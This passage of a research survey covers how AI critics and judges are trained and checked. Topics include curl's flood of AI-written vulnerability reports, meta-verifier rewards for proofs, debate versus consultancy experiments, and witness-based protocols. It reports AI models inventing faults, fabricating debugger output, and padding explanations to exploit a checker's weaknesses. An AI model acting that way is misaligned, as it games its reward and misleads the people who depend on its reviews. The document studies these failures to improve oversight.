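Extra time doesn't explain why some of these judges succeeded. The labellers who found hidden flaws in summaries needed at most ten minutes, while the freelancers who did no better than GPT-4 and the contractors who couldn't pick the working program had twenty.

A better explanation is that the successful judges had a specific fault to look for and an easy way to check it. A labeller could compare an objection with the text, and a reviewer working with CriticGPT could run the program. The freelancers knew only that an answer might be wrong somewhere, and they had to learn some law or surgery to check it. The contractors comparing programs had specific objections but couldn't run the code to test them.

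However, some of the contrast between good and bad results probably comes from how the experiments measured success. In the successful ones, Saunders and colleagues counted faults found, as did McAleese and colleagues in their main experiments, and that count tends to go up when a critic offers more suggestions. The experiments that counted correct decisions were harder to do well in, because a judge who accepts a false objection gets the answer wrong. Still, the share of valid objections barely fell in the summary experiment, so the labellers weren't simply copying everything.

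To settle this, researchers would need to give judges the same objections and vary only how easily they could check them. The comparison by Parrish and colleagues comes closest. Judges did better when they had quotations they could look up in the story, but adding the writers' arguments about those quotations didn't improve their results further.

### Vulnerability reports to curl

Judges outside the laboratory don't have an answer key, and they may have to keep judging for years. The maintainers of curl, free software for transferring data over the internet, are in this position. Anyone can send them a report claiming a security vulnerability. People who look for a vulnerability and find nothing don't write in, so every report claims to have found one.

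From 2019, the curl project paid for genuine reports. According to LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, rewards ranged from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and still a lead developer, told an audience that these rewards were why people submitting reports called everything critical.

By July 2025, the project had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, but the reports were getting worse. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-written reports, and that only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people worked on each report, each for at least half an hour and sometimes for as long as three hours. At the low end, that is 1.5 hours of work per report, or 30 hours for every genuine vulnerability.

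Some of these reports came with false evidence. Stenberg examined one in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report blamed a function that didn't exist and described a crash that didn't happen. It also included output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs, but nobody had run one. Debugger output is useful evidence only if the judge can repeat the session, because a model can make up the output as easily as it writes an argument.

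The curl project first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning reporters failed because they could open new accounts, and shaming them in public helped only a little. The project ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg said that slop had stopped being a problem in March. Developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, so better AI tools are a more likely explanation than curl's decision to stop paying.

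| Period | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | Worthless or invented reports |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day by May | 15% to 16% | Volume |
| November 2026, one AI scan | 45 at once | 11% | Ordinary bugs reported as vulnerabilities |

The maintainers' workload still grew. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 18 May 2026 that they had received 18 reports on one day that month, as many as in two months two years earlier. In October, after several days of about ten reports a day, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared and that every recent report had involved AI. The reports were usually accurate but hundreds of lines long, and they often came with a reproducer (a script or set of steps that triggers the fault).

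The scan in the last row came from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, went through the scan's 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong, because the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

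The scanner therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only five (11%) were serious enough to count as vulnerabilities. The 11% also reflects the maintainers' standards, since they had recently decided to treat more of the unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. No one else judged the cases, so we don't know how many of the maintainers' decisions were mistaken.

A reproducer makes it easy to check that a fault exists, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit the fault in practice, which depends on how people use curl. In his October talk, Stenberg said that assessing a report takes hours to days and that better reports take longer, although the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. The team doesn't need to do this analysis when a report is obviously fake.

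Stenberg also quoted an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take engineers 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan.

On 26 October, the maintainers began handling less serious reports in public so outsiders could help assess them. This spreads the work of checking among more people but doesn't reduce it. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explained that the team could quickly tell that over 90% of reports fell below the two highest severity levels. He welcomed the bugs OSS-Scanner had found, but said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

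## Training critics to raise real objections

The maintainers of curl could only sort through the reports they received. A developer who trains a critic can change what it reports, because training makes a model do more of whatever is rewarded. Rewarding a critic for pleasing people has drawbacks. CriticGPT, for example, invented more bugs at the settings where it found more real ones. Rewarding the critic when its verdict on a piece of work agrees with an expert's seems safer.

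### Two critiques, one reward

Consider this attempt to prove that if the square of a whole number *n* is even, then *n* is even.

> Suppose *n* is even. Then *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*, so *n*² = 4*k*² = 2(2*k*²), which is even. Therefore, if *n*² is even, *n* is even.

The algebra is right, but it proves the converse, that even numbers have even squares. An expert would give the proof 0 out of 1.

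Two critics score the proof 0. One objects that the proof starts by assuming that *n* is even, which it was supposed to show. The other objects that 2*k*² may not be a whole number when *k* is odd, so the last step of the algebra fails. The second objection is false, since twice the square of any whole number is a whole number (for *k* = 3 it is 18).

Shao and colleagues first trained DeepSeekMath-V2's critic with the reward 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is the critic's score for a proof and *s* is the expert's. This reward indirectly encourages a critic to look for real faults, because finding them helps it score proofs correctly. But a critic that recognizes a weak proof by its style and then invents a plausible fault also gets the full reward of 1 if its score matches the expert's.

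### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks the faults

Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 problems from math contests. A model wrote proofs, and experts scored a sample of them, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. They then trained their critic, the verifier, with the reward above.

Next, experts rated the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, then checks that the proof contains the steps the analysis attributes to it, that the faults exist, that the explanation of each fault is accurate, and that the faults justify the score. These checks cover the three tests of a substantive critique, because a verifier that scores a proof 0 over a slip of notation fails the check on its score.

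The meta-verifier gives an analysis 0 if all its reported faults are unreasonable and 0.5 if only some are. It also gives 0.5 if the faults are real but the score or the wording is wrong. Otherwise it gives 1. The verifier's new reward is

*R* = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta

where *R*_format is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 if not, *R*_score is the old reward, and *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The critic who noticed the circular assumption still gets 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The critic who invented a problem with 2*k*² gets 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and one who reported both faults would get 0.5.

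The meta-verifier judges only the faults that the analysis reports, so an analysis that reports none passes, however bad the proof is. *R*_score limits this loophole, because it would be 0 if the critic approved our flawed proof. A critic therefore loses reward for missing faults as well as for inventing them. The rating of 0.5 is a bigger weakness, because one invented fault among several real ones halves the reward, but nine more don't reduce it further.

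With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The improvement is probably real, but the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the quality, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The average also includes analyses that passed because they reported no faults.

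Shao and colleagues later used the two models to replace human labelling. The verifier wrote many analyses of each new proof, and a fault counted only if a majority of several meta-verifications confirmed it. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no fault was confirmed, the proof got 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. They report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. However, if the verifier never notices a certain kind of fault, a proof with only that kind of fault will be labelled 1, and the next verifier will learn to approve it.

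They also trained the model that writes the proofs to criticise its own work. The proof's score counted for 76% of the model's reward, and the quality of the self-criticism for 24%. A model that wrote a flawed proof and correctly explained the fatal error would get 0.24, while one that called the same proof correct would get nothing.

### Pointing at the fault in a picture

*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied meta-verification to images. Its verifier decides whether a picture matches the prompt that produced it and, if it doesn't, draws a box around the fault. A simple rule scores this box by dividing the area it shares with a reference box by the total area the two boxes cover. For example, two 10 × 10 boxes, one shifted 5 units to the right of the other, share 50 of the 150 square units they cover, so the score is one third.

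The researchers expected this rule to be harder to exploit than a reward in which another model judged whether the verifier's written explanation meant the same as a reference explanation. They tested both on ViVerBench, which measures the accuracy of verdicts on images. One verifier improved from 0.654 to 0.671 with boxes and 0.670 with explanations. A second improved from 0.650 to 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with explanations. Boxes were therefore no better than explanations for accuracy, but their reward took about a thousandth of the time to compute. A box shows only where the fault is, so a verifier that draws one around a hand with six fingers gets the same reward whether it detected the extra finger or mistook the skin colour for the fault.

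Zhang and colleagues also found a drawback in multiplying the two rewards. Because the location then counts only when the verdict is right, a verifier that catches 60% of faulty pictures gets no feedback about location on the other 40%. They therefore used each faulty picture twice, once to train the verdict and once to train the location. This raised the two verifiers' scores slightly, from 0.671 to 0.680 and from 0.661 to 0.668. However, the reward no longer requires the verdict and location for the same picture to agree.

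### Comparing faults with an expert's notes

DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier has to determine on its own whether a fault is real. For AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues gave theirs an expert's notes on the proof, which makes the task much easier. A reported fault matches the notes if it concerns the same step, gives materially the same reason, and is supported by the text of the proof. Otherwise, it is a false positive. If a critic objected to the first sentence of our proof because *n* might be negative, it would identify the right step but give the wrong reason, so the objection would count as a false positive.

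Experts don't have to record every problem after the first fatal error, so an objection to something after that error isn't a false positive merely because the notes omit it. Earlier objections that the notes omit do count as false positives, even though Recchia and colleagues found that experts often notice different faults. A critic can therefore lose marks for noticing a fault the expert missed.

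The meta-verifier then gives the whole analysis one of four scores:

- 1 for the right verdict with all the relevant faults and no significant false positives
- 0.75 for finding the main fault but missing smaller ones or adding a few minor false positives
- 0.5 for the right verdict with poor reasons
- 0 for the wrong verdict

This reward gives 0.5 to a critic that invents a fault in a flawed proof, while DeepSeekMath-V2's gives it 0. The table shows how this difference affects the expected reward of a critic that thinks a proof has an 80% chance of being fatally flawed but can't find the flaw. It assumes that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes and that the proof is either correct or fatally flawed.

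| Reward | Invent a fault | Approve the proof | Inventing pays if the chance of a flaw is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| AdvancedMathBench | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 0 | 0.2 | Never |

Kong and colleagues used their scores to train a verifier and compared it with one trained on verdicts alone. On 94 proofs not used in training, the original model rejected 51.6% of the invalid ones. Training on verdicts raised this to 67.3%, and training that also rewarded reasons raised it to 72.1%. The two trained verifiers accepted about the same share of valid proofs (65.5% and 66.1%). With so few proofs, the difference of about five points in rejecting invalid ones could easily be chance.

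The choice of training proofs had a larger effect. When the researchers added difficult proofs, most of them flawed, the verifier rejected 79.8% of invalid proofs but accepted only 56.8% of valid ones. They then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, while rejection of invalid ones fell only to 77.0%. A critic trained mostly on flawed work apparently learns to object, regardless of how the reward treats its reasons.

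### Rewarding reasons in comparisons

Many AI judges compare two answers instead of looking for faults in one. They explain their choices, and developers use the verdicts to train other models. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such judges give the same reasons as people. They split human annotators' written explanations into separate reasons and had a language model match these one to one with the judge's reasons. They call the share of human reasons that the judge also gave "rationale consistency".

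In one example, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. People preferred the second of two answers, partly because the first never named the game and exceeded the character limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also preferred the second answer, but only o3 gave any of the four human reasons, citing three. The smaller model praised the second answer's emojis and the heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without counting the characters.

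To train better judges, Wang and colleagues multiplied a reward for the choice (1 if right, 0 if wrong) by a reward for the reasons. The reward for the reasons, called average precision, is higher when the reasons that match human ones come earlier in the judge's list. To calculate it, they took the share of reasons up to and including each match that were matches, added these shares, and divided the sum by the number of human reasons. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge gives three, of which the first and third match. The reward for the reasons is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the second and third matched instead, it would be (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.29.

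This encourages judges to put their best reasons first, but a judge can add any number of false reasons after the last match without penalty.

The reward still worked well. Training on outcomes alone lowered rationale consistency from 25% to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. After outcome-only training, 62% of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18%. With the combined reward, such reasons almost disappeared. The larger of the two judges also made better choices, scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, with the combined reward and 75.7% with the outcome reward. Rewarding reasons without outcomes failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

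The method needs human reasons for every comparison, and it gives no credit for a good reason that the annotators missed. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, wanted to avoid both problems. They treat an explanation as a certificate that should establish the verdict by itself, and language models score it from 0 to 1 in three ways:

- **Soundness:** whether the cited evidence supports each claim and each inference follows. A conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise.
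- **Coverage:** how many of the important differences between the answers the explanation deals with, weighted by importance. The model that lists these differences doesn't see the explanation.
- **Decision support:** whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, on the least favourable assumption about everything the explanation leaves out.

To score decision support for programming answers, the method gives correctness a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose an explanation establishes only that answer A is more correct. In the worst case, B is better on everything else, so A's lead is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. Rescaling this from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1 gives a score of 0.40. If the explanation also established that A follows the instructions better, the lead would be 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and the score 0.65. This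 scoring makes sense for comparisons, but it would undervalue many good critiques, since one fatal bug can be enough to reject a program.

The overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores. An explanation that scores 1 for soundness, 0.8 for coverage and 0.1 for decision support gets 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.63.

Sun and colleagues collected eight judgments of each comparison from two models. When some verdicts were right and others wrong, they trained the judge to prefer a right one to a wrong one. When all eight were right, an outcome reward would have been the same for every judgment, so they trained the judge to prefer the best explanation to the worst, provided the gap in quality was large enough. About 3,000 of their 8,000 training pairs came from cases where all eight verdicts were right.

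Adding these pairs raised the share of JudgeBench comparisons that one judge got right with the answers in both orders from 39.1% to 42.6%, though some of that gain may come from having more training data. The explanations also became more similar to human ones, even though training had used no human explanations. The most convincing test changed one answer so that an important difference between the two no longer held. A judge that gave only stock reasons would not need to update its explanation after this change. The original judge updated its explanation 64.5% of the time, and the trained judge 88.9%.

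We can't use the benchmark scores to choose between the two methods, because the papers report different JudgeBench scores for another judge, GRAM-R² (81.0 in one and 43.7 in the other). Wang and colleagues' approach is more firmly based on human judgment. Sun and colleagues' approach is easier to extend, but it relies on models to identify which differences matter, and they tested it only on small judges.

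### When the checker can be fooled

All these methods trust whatever checks the critic's reasons instead of trusting the critic itself, and a critic under training will find the checker's weaknesses. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the damage this causes in a setting where they could compute the right reasons exactly. A set of rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's use of a tool based on ten features, such as the user's role. There were only 124,416 possible cases, so a program could work out which features mattered in each. A small model had to explain the decisions, and its true score fell if it cited irrelevant features or left out relevant ones.

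Training with the exact checker raised the model's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. A checker that looked only at the verdict did no better than chance at choosing the more accurate of two explanations. The model always got the verdict right, so it received the same reward whatever reasons it gave and learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

Another checker tested whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three mattered. This checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The same pattern appeared with other models and software, but the damage was less than half as large. Wang and colleagues' reward similarly allows padding because it doesn't penalize invented reasons at the end of a list, although the fall in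 vague reasons suggests their judge didn't exploit this much.

A language model did much better as the checker. In the single run that used one, the true score ended at 0.865, about the same as with the exact checker. The model's scores were sometimes too high or too low, but it usually ranked the explanations correctly, and this kind of training relies on the ranking.

The harm from a checker's mistakes also depends on whether they are predictable. Suppose a checker passes 10% of invented faults and 85% of real ones. If its mistakes are random, the critic still earns far more reward, on average, for reporting real faults. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a model can learn to exploit a systematic error but not a random one. If the checker passes invented faults only when they claim that a proof applied a theorem without checking its conditions, the critic can learn to make that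 claim about every proof. Enough random errors can still spoil training. When Arunkumar and colleagues made their checker misread each feature 15% of the time, the true score fell to 0.678.

### Is a stated fault easier to check?

Meta-verification would achieve little if checking a fault were as hard as finding one. The best evidence that it is easier comes from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b research-level proofs and asked whether each was valid. They also gave it proofs with one alleged error each and asked whether the error was real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. On a scale of how well it separated good cases from bad ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on alleged errors.

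Nie and colleagues then built a system in which one model proposes errors and another checks them. They set it to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions and counted how many invalid ones it rejected.

| Problems | Repeated votes on the whole solution | Checking proposed errors | The same, with a trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Research-level | 36% | 58% | 62% |

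Checking proposed errors also did better on the research-level problems when both methods used the same amount of computing, so extra computing doesn't explain the advantage. With stronger models, the system found mistakes in every one of a set of 11 OpenAI preprints on major mathematical problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main results held after the authors made corrections.

Even the trained checker left 38% of the invalid research-level solutions for experts to read. Some of these got through because nobody proposed the right error, so the figure doesn't measure checking alone. But length does make checking harder, especially when the complaint is that something is missing. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a model tried to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. It showed that a shortest curve would have to be a circle,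 but never that a shortest curve exists. A checker could refute the objection that existence was never proved by pointing to one step that proves it, but to confirm the objection, it has to read every step and be sure that none establishes existence in some other form. Gaps in reasoning and incomplete arguments made up almost 90% of the errors in the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted.

Checking is also unreliable when the checker can't run a test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares programs with visual puzzles. An invented account of what a program does can easily seem plausible to a reviewer who isn't running it, while an invented puzzle rule is hard to defend because it has to fit every worked example. In the weakest pairing of judge and critic, reviewers classed 30% to 75% of the correct rejections as lucky because the judge hadn't done the work to justify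 them. A critic can also defeat checking with an obfuscated argument.

Some questions have no agreed answer to check against. When Wang and colleagues collected human reasons for 350 comparisons of creative writing, they discarded 143 because the annotators disagreed. On the rest, their training raised rationale consistency by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 12 points on general tasks.

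For such questions, a checker must be able to leave an objection unresolved, as in the protocol of Marro and colleagues. Liu and colleagues likewise told their checker to answer "unclear" when unsure and never to guess that a criticism was refuted. But a trainer must still decide how much to reward an unresolved objection. If the reward is the same as for a confirmed one, the critic will learn to write objections that nobody can settle. If there is no reward, the critic will keep to faults it can demonstrate and stop raising matters of judgment, which may be the most important ones. Sun and colleagues leave a comparison out of training if their model finds no checkable difference between the answers. That avoids both problems, but the judge then gets no training on the cases where its reasons are hardest to check.

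## Arranging critics and judges so that objections get checked

A developer who can't retrain a critic can still decide who chooses the critic's verdict, whether anyone answers the critic, and what an objection must contain before the judge considers it. These decisions determine how much the judge has to accept without checking.

### Who chooses the verdict

Much of the early evidence for debate comes from experiments that assigned debaters the answers they defended. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. In debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, one copy argued for its assigned answer, and the judge could ask it questions. A program marked every quotation that matched the story, and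 the researchers told judges to trust only those.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the consultants and debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model preferred. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the selection. This suggests that rewarding a critic for winning does less harm when an opponent can answer back. But the debaters had verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues point out that without these a debater could make up a different story to fit the wrong answer.

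Another reason consultancy did badly is that half of the consultants had to defend a wrong answer. In March 2024, Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, argued for comparing debate with open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers. If an adviser is right 88% of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 88% of the time, even with no opponent and no skill at judging. Debate has to beat that figure, rather than 54%, to show that a second debater helps.

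Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested both kinds of procedure on nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, maths, code and questions about images. When models were assigned the answers they argued for, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Most judges were also more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. When everyone had the same information, debate gave judges of middling ability little or no advantage over answering alone, and it made the strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, less accurate on the text questions.

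To study free choice, they reused transcripts from the assigned version, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the answer the adviser's model gave on its own. In open debate, the opponent still had to defend the other answer. The model's own answer was right 88% of the time on questions about an article, 84% on other text questions and 71% on questions with images.

Judges believed open consultants about equally often whether they were right or wrong. In open debate, judges rejected many more of the model's wrong answers, but also somewhat more of its right ones. On questions about an article, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate.

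An invented example shows why a developer might still prefer debate. Suppose a model chooses the right answer 84% of the time, and the judge sides with an open consultant 90% of the time, whether the consultant is right or wrong. The judge is right on 77% of questions. In debate, the judge sides with the model on 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The judge is right on 75% of questions. The accuracies are close, but 16% of the answers the judge approves are wrong in consultancy, compared with 11% in debate. Training on the judge's approval would reinforce those wrong answers.

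Letting the critic choose its verdict is therefore the better default. The judge can then use the verdict as evidence, as the probability example in the first section showed, and the critic doesn't need to invent faults in good work. Assigning the verdict still makes sense for the purposes described earlier, such as testing how a judge handles a misleading critic.

### One critique or an exchange

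*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) is the fullest test of critics that decide for themselves whether to agree with an answer. A strong model, the proposer, answered a question and defended its answer. A copy of the same model, acting as the critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model, which could see the question and the whole answer, judged whether the answer was right. The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer and no critic replied.

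The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new grid. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of those answers that the judge identifies and the share of its verdicts of that kind that are right. If 74% of answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because it never identifies an incorrect answer.

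Another model, Claude Opus, read samples of the judges' reasoning and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking, for example by tracing the code. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when its verdict was right.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
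| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

On the three successful pairings, debate mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong answers. With Gemini, for instance, the judge accepted wrong answers in 18.3% of all cases without debate and 8.3% with it, and rejected no more right answers than before.

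Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critique instead of summarising it. Both conditions held for the first three pairings and both failed for the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better. Both judges also did less checking when they had a critique.

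Because the conditions held or failed together across the five pairings, the results can't show whether each is necessary. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so general ability could explain part of the difference in results. A further experiment does support the condition about the critic's skill. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the same model as the critic, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The critic had less to add because the stronger judge did much better without it, not because debate had become worse.

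The results also depended on the judge's instructions, which originally told it to distrust the proposer's defence and trace an example itself. A simpler prompt improved the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score in consultancy and halved the gain from debate to 7.3 points, so the sceptical instructions had inflated debate's advantage. They could also lead the judge to invent faults. In one case, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge claimed that it would write to position −1 of a list and corrupt the last entry, which the preceding line of code made impossible. Removing the sceptical instructions does not always help, however, because the gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler prompt.

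Even critics that were free to agree objected to correct answers in 0.8% and 1.7% of the puzzle debates and in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates. Because critics agreed with most answers, these baseless objections were a larger share of the objections they raised, about 3% and 8% on puzzles, 15% and 17% for the two larger critics on code, and 33% for the smallest. The true shares may be higher, because these counts leave out invented faults in answers that were wrong for another reason.

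In one such objection, a critic traced a correct program by hand but left out the step that decreases a counter at the end of each pass, so it concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace.

That exchange might have helped an attentive judge, but rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. On the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the answer and the critic's first message. On code, the full debate used about twice as much text. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

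Rebuttals may matter more when a model is learning to win the judge's approval. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated the pressure of such learning without training any models. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimated how likely each solution was to be correct, and the researchers checked whether the solutions it rated highest were correct.

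On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's rating alone led to higher ratings but fewer correct solutions. Adding a critic prevented this. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made no clear difference to accuracy.

These results are tentative because they come from so few questions. But they suggest using a single critique to grade finished work, and testing whether a rebuttal helps before using the judge's verdicts as a reward.

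The critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* chose their own side, so applying its results to assigned verdicts is an inference. On the successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own. A judge could get that close by checking the critic's reasons or by copying its verdict. The reviews of the judges' reasoning suggest that they did check, but can't show how much the verdict alone contributed. Copying an assigned verdict would be useless, so any gain would have to come from the reasons. Arcadia Alignment's critics are closer to this case because they tried to lower the judge's rating of every solution, right or wrong. A direct test would give the same critics assigned verdicts and measure how much of the gain remained.

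### Requiring a witness

A judge who tends to summarise arguments may still check a specific item, or witness, if the rules require the critic to supply one. Marro and colleagues built their protocol around such witnesses. The table shows what happens when a verifier upholds each of their three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Example of a witness | Result if upheld |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | A counterexample or a failing test | The critic wins |
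| The question is faulty | Two readings that give different answers | The question is dropped |
| The answer is too obscure to check | A major step with no justification | The critic wins |

Their definition of a valid critique assumes that the verifier never upholds a bad witness. Because a real judge may uphold one, the procedure for settling disputes matters a great deal.

In their experiments, the critic and the answer's author could discuss the claim for up to five turns each. Every model not involved in the dispute then voted. A unanimous vote was final. Otherwise, the claim went to a person, who read the witness and the discussion. Under the rules, a critique fails if it names the wrong fault, even if the answer is flawed. For example, a critic that calls a proof circular loses if the real problem is a missing case. Objections about only trivial matters also fail.

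A critique that mixes real and false objections succeeds if at least one objection identifies a real error. This rule would reward critics for padding their critiques, so the researchers could reject any with too many claims, though they never had to.

One dispute shows why it helps to involve a person when the models disagree. An answer used the name "trace norm" for a quantity that is really the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. For a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 4, for example, the trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7, while the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The critic pointed out the mistake, the author admitted it, and every model on the panel except GPT-3.5 upheld the objection. GPT-3.5 voted for the author, although its own explanation described the critique as valid, and that vote sent the claim to a person.

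The experiments used eight models and 352 maths questions that the models had written. Critics accepted 1,201 answers and objected to about 620. The panel unanimously upheld 566 of those objections and rejected 10, leaving 44 for people to decide. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed even when weak models such as GPT-3.5 made the final decisions.

This is good evidence that a weak judge can confirm a sound objection when it comes with a witness, but much weaker evidence that the judge can spot a bad objection, because there were so few. A judge who upheld every objection would have matched the panel on 98% of its unanimous decisions. The critics could accept an answer instead of objecting to it, and they could revise a critique up to four times before submitting it. If critics were assigned their verdicts, there would probably be many more bad witnesses to catch.

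An answer can also survive because no critic found its error. Another model judged that 4.2% of pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs had to be wrong. The figure was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and below 0.5% for pairs of the strongest models.

A witness can mislead a judge if the standard behind it is wrong. While building a cleaner version of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, Elasky's team found possible problems in the instructions or tests of 57% of them. One task was to produce a series of dates with both endpoints included. From 1 to 10 January, that gives ten dates, but the test required nine. A critic could truthfully report that a correct program fails this test, and a judge who ran the test would confirm it. The judge therefore has to check whether the test matches the task,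 as well as whether the program passes the test.

### Adding a critic of the critic

If judging a critique is easier than judging the work, judging a critique of the critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 32 university graduates in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. Some answered multiple-choice questions. Others saw two of those answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. People at the next level saw two of these critiques along with the original answers, and so on.

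Accuracy rose at every level, but each level also drew on more people's work. The researchers therefore compared each result with a majority vote among lower-level answers that took about the same total effort.

| Questions | Measure | Answers | Critiques | Critiques of critiques | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Individual accuracy | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| School maths | Vote with equal effort | 86% | 88% | 91% | 94% |
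| College English | Individual accuracy | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| College English | Vote with equal effort | 57% | 63% | 63% | 67% |

In maths, most of the 28-point improvement disappears when effort is equal. The remaining 8 points amount to five questions out of 64. The extra levels may well help people, but a simple vote provides much of the benefit.

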